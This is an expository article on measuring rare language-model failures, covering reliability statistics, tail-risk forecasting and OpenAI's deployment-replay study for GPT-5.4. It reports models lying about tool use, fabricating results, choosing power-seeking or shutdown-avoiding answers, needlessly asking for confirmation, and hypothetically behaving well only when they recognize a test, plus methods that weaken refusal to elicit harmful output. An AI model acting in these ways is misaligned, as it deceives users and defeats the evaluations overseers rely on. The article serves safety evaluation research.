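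Grouping can also create an apparent difference between models. In the comparison above, the first model had 23 failures and the second had 46. If 24 of the second model's failures came from one user with a working attack, and every other failure of either model came from a different user, then each model's failures came from 23 users. The second model still failed more often in that period, and the attacker's 24 failures may have done real harm. But the data give little reason to expect twice as many failures from it next month, because the attacker may have left or a hundred others may have started doing the same.

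Groups of agents are an extreme case. If 500 copies of an agent can exchange messages and one persuades the rest to break a rule, a log could contain 500 failures with one cause. If no such message happens to circulate during a test, 500 clean runs may provide little more evidence than one clean run of the group.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sampled many replies to each of about 90 prompts from an existing safety test. Models with similar scores after a few replies per prompt sometimes had quite different failure rates after many. Broadwater's calculations treat each reply as an independent trial, and he acknowledges that if replies are correlated, the estimates will look more certain than they are.

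Even if repeated replies to one prompt are independent, they don't show how the model answers other prompts. A tester could collect 30 million clean replies by sampling 1,000 prompts 30,000 times each. This would show that each of those prompts has a low elicitation probability. But the tester would have tried only 1,000 prompts, so by the rule of three, up to 3 in 1,000 prompts of the same kind could regularly produce failures.

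Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards, each measured in a modest test, can greatly understate how often both fail if their failures are related. Suppose a model writes a dangerous reply in 1 of 10,000 conversations, and a separate filter missed 1 in 1,000 dangerous replies when its makers tested it. Multiplying these rates gives 1 in 10 million. But if half of the model's dangerous replies are in a code that the filter can't read, a dangerous reply will reach the user in at least 1 in 20,000 conversations, which is 500 times the calculated rate.

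*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) analyzes the mistake of assuming that failures are independent in aircraft software. Engineers sometimes have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority result, so that the system fails only if at least two programs are wrong at once. If each program runs once per second, fails once in a million runs, and fails independently of the others, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing per hour. Without the assumption of independence, the chance could be as high as about 1 in 100. Testing can't establish that the programs fail independently, because joint failures would have to be so rare that nobody could run the system long enough to count them.

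### The argument that testing cannot be enough

Engineers had worked out many of these limits by the early 1990s. The most quoted safety requirement for civil aircraft at the time was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

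*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives an example of a reliability standard that testers could not show software met. The system is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once in about 10 billion hours. At that rate, testers who ran 10,000 copies around the clock would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

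Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how likely a system is to keep working after a test with no failures. They imagined an observer who, before the test, considers every failure rate equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of surviving another s hours at t ÷ (t + s). For example, the observer should give a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing an even chance of surviving another 1,000.

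A good test result gives a large service little reassurance. By the formula, after 30 million conversations without a failure, the chance that the next 100 million will also have none is 30 ÷ 130, or 23%. A service with 100 million conversations a day would therefore probably have a failure on its first day. This is consistent with a bound of 1 in 10 million on the failure rate, because a model that failed at that rate would have about ten failures that day.

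Finding and fixing faults helps, but it helps less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to be found first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a military-style command and control system whose testers fixed each fault as they found it. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

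In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied similar reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no more deadly. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by the death rate per mile is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

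The fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take more than 500 years, to show with 80% power that self-driving cars have a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers. This estimate is optimistic because Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as known exactly. The same comparison takes about 65 million miles for reported crashes, which are far more common than deaths.

Later research on driverless cars has relied on those more common outcomes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, compares crash rates using miles the cars had already driven. The researchers first had to do a lot of work to adjust for differences between the crash reports companies file and those about human drivers. A lower crash rate is encouraging, but doesn't by itself show how much lower the death rate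 is.

Unlike with cars and aircraft, a developer can run many copies of a language model at once and have thousands of test conversations in the time a person takes to have one. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a day in use and testers can run ten inputs per second, it could meet the aircraft standard after about 1.3 years of testing. But they add that testers must also judge whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

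Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject after computers had become much faster. They wrote that very long simulated tests had become feasible but that the main doubts had shifted, for example to whether the "test oracle", the mechanism that judges each output, could be trusted. For a language model the oracle is the grader, so a developer who can cheaply produce 30 million test conversations still faces all the problems of false alarms and missed failures. The simulated users must also resemble real ones.

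A developer could instead release the model and count its failures. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) calculates that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in about six weeks, and concludes that "widespread deployment will be the true test". But the public bears the failures. To measure a rate of 1 in 10 million from 230 million real conversations, the developer would have to let about 23 failures happen. That may be acceptable for insults, but not for the most severe failures.

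### The Bayesian reply

Developers and engineers usually know something about a system before they count its failures. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) object that earlier calculations about road testing ignore this knowledge. They argue that using it could greatly reduce the miles needed if a car's design gives good reason to expect safety. Their Bayesian method starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates them as the results come in.

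A prior estimate of the failure rate can greatly reduce the number of test conversations needed. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that her model fails once in 100 million conversations, and thinks there is a 10% chance that a serious flaw makes it fail once in a million. She then runs 3 million conversations and sees no failures. The chance of this result is about 5% if the flaw exists and 97% if it doesn't, so she should lower her probability of the flaw from 10% to about 0.6%. She is now more than 99% sure of a failure rate that would take 300 million conversations without a failure to establish by the rule of three.

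Almost all of that confidence depends on her belief that the model is either very safe or a hundred times worse. If the flaw would make the model fail once in 50 million conversations, 3 million clean conversations would be nearly as likely with the flaw as without it. The probability of the flaw would fall only from 10% to 9.7%.

Zhao and colleagues use *conservative Bayesian inference* to guard against convenient assumptions of this kind. The assessor commits to only a few beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some value, and the calculation uses the least favorable prior that fits them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* that the approach can turn limited prior knowledge into useful claims without dangerous optimism, but they accept that some reliability targets will remain too high to verify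 in practice.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when no events have occurred, different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting answers. After 30 million clean conversations, for example, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally plausible gives an expected rate of 1 in 30 million. Another common "ignorance" prior gives 1 in 60 million, and a third gives no usable prediction. The paper recommends stating what one actually believes, and says it is "better to be candid than conservative."

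Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian calculations to show how little a short test adds to a strong claim. In one of their examples, an engineer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has at least an even chance of running for a million hours. The engineer would have had to put that chance at 46% before the test, and the test would raise it by only four percentage points. In such a case, nearly all the support for the claim comes from the prior, so the prior needs good evidence behind it.

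A developer's record with earlier models is one possible source of evidence. Suppose each new model is an independent attempt with the same unknown chance of being safe enough, and the developer initially considers all values of that chance equally likely. After n successes in n attempts, the probability that the next model is safe enough is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After five successes this is 6/7, which leaves about a 14% chance that the sixth model is not safe enough. This assumes that the first five are known to have been safe enough and that the sixth resembles them. Littlewood and Strigini note that software engineers have no good measure of such similarity. Small changes to a program can also have disproportionately large effects, whereas bridge builders can add a safety margin and expect it to help.

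Other evidence can come from pre-release tests or from inspecting the model's internal workings. The Bayesian reply works only if the developer doesn't count the same evidence in both the prior and the test results, and if the tests can distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one. If the flaw in the example above made the model behave well whenever it recognized a test and badly otherwise, and it recognized every test, 3 million clean test conversations would be equally likely with or without the flaw. The developer should then still give the flaw a 10% probability. Samples of real use avoid this problem if the model doesn't mistake real users for testers, but they are available only after release.

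Engineers still disagree about whether to estimate probabilities for very rare failures. Some whom Littlewood and Strigini respect think that doing so for design faults is infeasible and invites self-deception. Others argue that because such probabilities can't be proved, aircraft software should be certified by its development practices. Littlewood and Strigini reply that preferring one set of practices to another already implies a claim about how often the resulting systems will fail. They would rather state that claim as a probability and admit it if confidence in it is low.

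Their 1993 paper also describes how to reduce the need for extreme reliability claims by designing the surroundings so that safety doesn't depend on near-perfect software. British guidelines for nuclear plants allowed engineers to assume, at best, one failure for every 10,000 times safety-critical software was called upon, and separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. For an agent, a developer might require a person's approval before it can delete files or send money. Ordinary testing can support an error rate of 1 in 10,000, since it takes about 30,000 representative, correctly graded tasks with no failures. The developer would still have to check that the approvers don't tend to miss the same errors as the agent.

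## Extrapolating from a small test to millions of uses

The rule of three uses only a count of failures, so a test in which the model nearly failed many times gives the same bound as one in which it never came close. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce 99 refusals and then a dangerous answer. In a small test, researchers can measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply fails, and then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts to the much larger number of prompts that users will send.

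### A probability for each prompt

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, of which ten have an elicitation probability of 1% and the rest are practically safe. A tester who takes one reply per prompt has a 90% chance of seeing no failures at all. If she takes 500 replies to each prompt, she can expect about five failures from each of the ten and will almost certainly find them.

If users send the same mix of prompts, the model will fail on about 1 in 10,000 of them, which is the average elicitation probability. A tester who needed only that average would estimate it better by trying 500,000 different prompts once each. But sampling each prompt repeatedly also shows how the risk varies between prompts, and the extrapolation depends on that variation.

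*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing one reply per request can miss harmful replies that a model sometimes gives. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests, without any tricks for getting past refusals, to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, a grader judged its reply harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate in the first test but a lower rate, 63.9%, in the second.

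Some of those replies may have been false alarms. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless replies has a 63% chance of flagging at least one reply in a set of 10,000. But the grader used here flagged replies to only 17.9% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its false-positive rate can't have been as high as 1 in 10,000 for every model.

### Fitting a line to the riskiest prompts

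Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, use elicitation probabilities to forecast risks in deployments larger than the test. With a test of 1,000 prompts, the method works like this:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each prompt, either by drawing many replies or, if the behavior is one exact sentence, by calculating it from the probabilities the model gives to each word.
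2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. About 1 prompt in 1,000 should score as high as the top one, and about 1 in 100 as high as the tenth.
4. Plot the logarithm of that rarity against the score and fit a straight line through the ten points.
5. Extend the line to 1 prompt in n, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

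Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel type. They justify this partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so the accuracy of the forecasts is a better test of the assumption. Far enough into the tail of a Gumbel-type distribution, each equal increase in score makes prompts rarer by the same factor.

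Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the original probability, log p, by the same fraction. In the hypothetical example below, that fraction is one half, so p rises from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ and then to 10⁻².

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 |
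| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | −1.53 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | −0.83 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 3 | −0.14 |

A test of 1,000 prompts can supply only the first two rows, and the rest are forecasts. In this example, the riskiest test prompt causes a failure once in 10,000 tries, but 100,000 prompts would include one that causes a failure once in ten tries.

Small errors in the measured rows can change the forecast a lot. If the riskiest of the 1,000 test prompts had a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 90. Fitting the line to ten points makes it less dependent on any one prompt, but all ten come from the top 1% of a single test set.

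### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. *Behavior frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n prompts once:

**aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)**

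Suppose that, of 1,000 prompts, one has an elicitation probability of 10%, nine have 1%, and the other 990 have 0.01%. The worst-query risk is the highest of these probabilities, 10%. Only one prompt exceeds a threshold of 5%, so the behavior frequency at that threshold is 1 in 1,000. The chance that the model answers all 1,000 without failing is 0.9 × 0.99⁹ × 0.9999⁹⁹⁰, or about 74.5%, so the aggregate risk is about 25.5%. With 10,000 prompts in the same proportions, the worst-query risk and the behavior frequency would be unchanged, but the aggregate risk would be about 95%.

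If even one failure would be a disaster, aggregate risk is the most relevant of the three measures. It is less useful for common failures because it soon gets close to 100%, while the expected number of failures, which is the sum of the elicitation probabilities, keeps growing with the number of prompts. In the example, that sum is 0.289 per 1,000 prompts, or 289 per million. The 990 low-risk prompts contribute about a third of it, nearly as much as the single riskiest prompt, so a developer who fixed only the riskiest prompt would leave most of the failures.

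### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful. They split the prompts into small test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared each forecast of worst-query risk with the true value in the deployment set, for two Claude models and their base models (versions without the later training). In most cases the behavior was producing one exact harmful sentence, since calculating its probability takes little compute.

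They compared the method with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts, not only the riskiest ten. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Result | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
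| Average error, behavior frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Average error, aggregate risk (tests of 1,000) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight-line forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. Many of these misses may have had little practical importance, because the probability of one exact sentence can be extremely small. The average errors were all below 0.02 when measured as plain differences between probabilities.

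Jones and colleagues report a better result for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, where 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, quotes this figure and not the 72%, which includes forecasts from as few as 100 prompts. The summary also describes forecasts for millions of prompts, but the largest check of worst-query risk used 90,000. The researchers checked aggregate risk for up to 500,000 prompts, but drew them repeatedly from the same 100,000.

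A smaller experiment is closer to the question a developer would ask. The researchers drew at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether each reply contained a key piece of the dangerous information. They used only substances for which no prompt in a sample of 100 had drawn out that piece at least half the time. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt in the larger set would do so.

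Jones and colleagues also tested ordinary uses. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions that gave a Claude model various jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When they forecast the highest probability of choosing such an answer, their method had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. On questions where no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so their method's advantage was smaller where a developer would most need a forecast. They caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does with more open-ended prompts.

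### Estimating very small probabilities

A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 95% chance of producing no failures in 500 replies. *Importance sampling* can estimate such a probability by drawing replies from a different model that fails more often and then correcting for the difference. Each reply gets a weight of p/q, where p is the probability that the model being tested would write it and q is the probability that the other model would. The estimate is the sum of the failing replies' weights divided by the total number of replies drawn.

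Suppose only one dangerous reply is possible. The tested model writes it once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe model once in five, so the reply's weight is 0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005. Of 500 replies from the unsafe model, about 100 will be dangerous. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, which is the tested model's actual rate of dangerous replies.

The method can go badly wrong if the unsafe model rarely produces one of the tested model's failures. Say the tested model writes a second dangerous reply once in 10,000 tries, but the unsafe model writes it only once in 100,000. Then 500 replies from the unsafe model will not include it 99.5% of the time, and the estimate will be about half the true risk. In the remaining cases, one reply with a weight of 10 will make the estimate about 100 times too high. The average over many repetitions is still correct, but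 a developer who runs the test once will probably underestimate the risk.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways to estimate how often small language models produce a rare output. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that led to the output, gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal scores. Both methods were better than ordinary sampling.

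Angell and colleagues instead keep the prompt fixed and change the model. They make a less safe version by weakening the pattern of internal activity linked to refusing. To keep its replies close to ones the original might write, they can blend the two models' word choices or have the original take over after the first few words. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to produce about the same estimates, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

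The researchers checked the method's estimates against 10,000 ordinary replies per request and left out requests that had produced no harmful replies. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the method's much lower estimates, some below 1 in 100 billion, are accurate. The method also requires the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have.

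Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend the next-word scores of the original, safe model and an unsafe version in varying proportions, then measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. On a logarithmic scale, the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as the original model's share increased. For example, if blends with 60%, 70% and 80% of the original comply 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, extending the line to 100% gives an estimated compliance rate of 1 in 100,000 for the original model.

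Pernice and Aranguri tested this on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, using prompts that had produced no harmful reply in 100 tries. The method distinguished prompts that would produce a harmful reply within 100,000 tries from those that wouldn't. It did this as well as ordinary sampling that used up to 30 times as many replies. This test measures how well the method ranks prompts by risk, not how accurate its probability estimates are. Pernice and Aranguri note that the straight line is only an observed pattern and might not hold elsewhere.

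*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders can estimate rare behavior without access to a model's weights. The researchers studied replies that were thousands of words long or repetitive. Their method generates random prompts, keeps the tenth with the most extreme replies, creates variations whose replies are at least as extreme, and repeats the process. If 30% of the prompts pass the final threshold after two rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The researchers estimated that GPT-5.4 would write at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), including hidden reasoning, for about 1.3% of their prompts, which are strings of semi-random word pieces that few people would type.

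### Why the line can be too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify where the errors in the straight-line forecast come from. One error, which usually makes the forecast too high, comes from treating the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts as a 1-in-1,000 prompt. On average, on a logarithmic scale, its rarity is closer to 1 in 1,800. The tenth riskiest is much nearer its assumed rarity, at about 1 in 105 instead of 1 in 100. The method therefore spreads the rise in risk over too short a range of rarity, so the forecast climbs too fast. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of their worst-query forecasts were too low.

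A conference abstract of the same research, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, calls this bias "safety-favorable". But other errors can outweigh it, so it isn't a dependable safety margin. If the true relation curves upward, the line will tend to be too low. It can also be much too low if the test contains no examples of a rare, dangerous kind of prompt. For example, if 1 in 10,000 prompts is of this kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none, but a deployment of a million will contain about 100.

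Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They took prompts that the collection marks as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050, about eight times as many, and were too low by a factor of about 60, even though both sets came from the same collection. Real prompts may be harder to extrapolate from than the machine-written ones in the Anthropic study because they include a greater number of rare kinds, but the two studies also used different models and measures of failure.

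A better formula won't help if a model's behavior on common prompts is a poor guide to its behavior on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself so that the riskiest prompts fall closer to the line. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only lowered the risk. Such training could also make the score misleading, because the score covered only the first word of the reply and a model could have learned to leak the password later. The researchers found no leaks in thousands of longer replies from a trained model. However, the models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models are thought to have.

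### The same-distribution assumption

Researchers checked these forecasts and estimates against held-out or additional samples from the same source, and none of the papers compares them with a released model's later behavior. Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, all written by the same model from the same instructions. The 86% figure therefore measures how well they could predict the effect of having more prompts of the same kind, not what happens when real people use the model.

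The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts are independent draws from the same distribution, so each kind of prompt is equally likely in either. Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when this assumption is false. They hope developers can build suitable tests from past conversations or small trial releases, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a new model and users may find new uses for it.

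Angell and colleagues also tested a forecast on unseen prompts. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings as the test, and closely predicted the worst risks in the other 70%. But they split the prompts at random, so nearly every request had wordings in both groups. The experiment shows that the forecast works for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting for new requests.

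Rewording a request can greatly change the risk. For one hateful request, the model Phi-4 had an estimated elicitation probability of about 1 in a million, but the riskiest of 25 rewordings, none of them designed as an attack, raised it to 19%. A test with only one wording of each request could therefore miss most of the risk, even if it covers every topic that users will raise.

Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts with the help of a second language model, and replacing that second model changed some of their estimates by up to a factor of about 100. For one Nvidia model, the estimated share of extremely long replies fell from 54.5% to 0.93%. They describe their results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

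In their password game, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the other types. This mismatch raised the squared forecast error from 3.08 to 13.83. Training could correct for this, but only with samples of the deployment prompts, which a developer won't have for an attack that nobody has invented yet.

It is also hard to confirm that test prompts are similar enough to real ones. Suppose the test prompts match real use exactly, except that 1 in 100,000 real prompts contains a new attack that works half the time. A sample of 1,000 real prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such attack, so it would look just like the test. If the model otherwise fails once in 10 million prompts, the developer would expect 0.1 failures per million prompts but get about five. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that two distributions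 can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference, yet their riskiest prompts can differ by any amount if the deployment is large enough.

After release, a developer can partly test the assumption without waiting for severe failures. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment as a warning sign. The developer could take a fresh sample of users' prompts, measure their elicitation probabilities, and check whether the highest fall near the line from the original test. If they are far above it, the forecast was too low. But the fresh sample can also miss very rare kinds of prompt.

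Long conversations and agents' tasks are harder to test this way, because what the user or a tool sends next depends on what the model just did. An elicitation probability for a fixed prompt covers only one step. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges, with models that don't reason step by step before answering. They suggest simulating users to extend their method to longer conversations, but the forecast would then also depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. Williams and colleagues reduce this problem by replaying the openings of real conversations, but grade only the model's next reply.

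## A forecast checked against real traffic: the GPT-5 replay study

Unlike the studies in the previous section, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI checked their forecasts against a released model. They forecast how often each of 20 kinds of failure would occur when GPT-5.4 was used in ChatGPT, then counted the failures after its release in March 2026. On their main test, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as the previous model. The forecasts were better at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common, at least when the change was large.

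### Replaying conversations

The team calls its method *deployment simulation*. It works like this:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Have an automated auditor search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and add any it finds to the list.
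5. Fix the grader's instructions for every category on the list and count the failures. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
6. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

Suppose a user asks GPT-5.2 for a train time, gets a wrong answer, and asks whether it really looked the time up. GPT-5.4 receives the same conversation, ending with that question, and writes its own answer. If it falsely claims to have looked the time up, the grader counts a failure. If 20 of 100,000 replayed turns contain such a false claim, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.

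The replay stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have reacted to GPT-5.4 or how the conversation would have continued. Williams and colleagues write that, in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

Eleven of the 20 categories are kinds of prohibited or harmful content, such as harassment, sexual content and encouraging emotional dependence on the chatbot. Eight are mostly forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to work in the background. The last is a statement in the model's reasoning that it is being evaluated, which isn't a failure in itself. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies. For dishonesty and evasion, it also read the reasoning the graded model wrote before its reply.

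The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The team could make forecasts for only three of the four models, because GPT-5 had no predecessor in the series whose conversations could be replayed. The team committed to its forecasts for GPT-5.4 without knowing the outcome, but the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

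The sample leaves out much of OpenAI's traffic. It includes only users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, software that calls the models directly, the coding agent Codex, and every conversation with an attached file. The sample would therefore omit a case where a model invented a clause in an uploaded contract. People who want help with something illegal may also be more likely to use temporary chats.

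### The registered forecasts

Researchers *preregister* a study by filing their predictions and planned tests before they see the results, so that they can't adjust either one to fit. Williams and colleagues first did this on March 6, 2026. They say this was before GPT-5.4's release, but their measurement period began on March 12, seven days after release, which implies that the model came out on March 5, the day before they filed. They then made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, keeping the same categories, scoring rule and tests. They filed these forecasts more than a month after release, but report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21.

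The team compared the replay with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that each failure will stay as common as it was with GPT-5.2. The other uses scores on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, the kind of test on which GPT-5.5 broke the harassment policy in about 18% of its replies. For each category, the researchers fitted a line relating the scores of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to their real failure rates, then used it to estimate the rate for GPT-5.4. This second forecast covers only nine categories, all of them prohibited content.

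They scored every forecast with the *negative log-likelihood*, a penalty that grows as the observed outcome becomes less likely under the forecast. If the forecast rate is p, and N turns contain K failures, the average penalty per turn is

**−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N**

In the long run the penalty is lowest for the true rate, so a forecaster gains nothing by shading an estimate up or down.

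*Calculator hacking* shows how the rule works. The team uses this name for cases where a model does a calculation with its browser tool but behaves as though it had run a search. GPT-5.2 did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 turns. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecast was 1.7 and the observed rate was 35.2. Over 100,000 turns, the replay forecast gets a penalty of about 388, which is about 56 points worse than the 332 from using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast.

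The rule gives far more weight to common failures than to rare ones. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, which made the score about 105 points worse than a perfect forecast would have. Extremist content was about 70 times rarer, and a forecast off by a factor of 3.5 made the score only about 2.5 points worse. A method could therefore score well by predicting common failures accurately, even if it was badly wrong about rare ones.

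To find out whether a difference in scores could be luck, the team took the replay's lead or deficit in each category and recalculated the average with every possible combination of plus and minus signs, about a million for 20 categories. The p-value is the share of combinations that favor the replay at least as much as the actual result. Williams and colleagues report the outcome for all three versions of the analysis:

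| Version | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of March 6 | Better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Forecasts of April 20 | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The March forecasts, the only ones the team made before the measurement period, didn't beat either baseline at the usual 5% level.

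The corrections came after the team had seen the outcomes. One fixed a programming error that had made the Challenging Prompts baseline look worse than it was. The other fixed GPT-5.2's registered rate of fabricated facts, which had been mistyped as 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7. The typo made "same as last time" look like a poor forecast for GPT-5.4, which fabricated facts in 322.3 of 100,000 turns. Fixing it accounts for nearly all of the change between the second and third results against GPT-5.2's rates.

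The p-value of 0.047 is weak evidence that the replay beats the difficult prompts. Williams and colleagues write that readers shouldn't treat it as confirmatory, because they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes. Two of the nine categories account for about three-quarters of the replay's advantage. In one of them, help with nonviolent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 failed on none of the difficult prompts, so the fitted line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, while the real rate was 11.4. A line through three points is a crude way to convert scores into rates, and a better conversion might have closed some of the gap.

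The replay's failure to beat GPT-5.2's rates also depends on a few categories. It lost about 100 points on fabricated facts alone, and without that category its average score would have been better than the baseline's. The counts for fabricated facts may also be unreliable. In its safety document for GPT-5.5, OpenAI wrote that removing personal details from conversations may cause false positives in this category, possibly at different rates for different models. But the replay also gained about 97 points on lying about tools, and without that category it would have lost by much more. Preregistration is meant to prevent researchers from dropping categories after seeing the results.

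### Which forecasts were wrong

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement of the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the three launches. For a forecast of 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a real rate of 15 or about 6.7. The announcement adds that the largest errors can be roughly ten times bigger. The results for GPT-5.4 include both very good and very bad forecasts (rates are per 100,000 turns):

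| Failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
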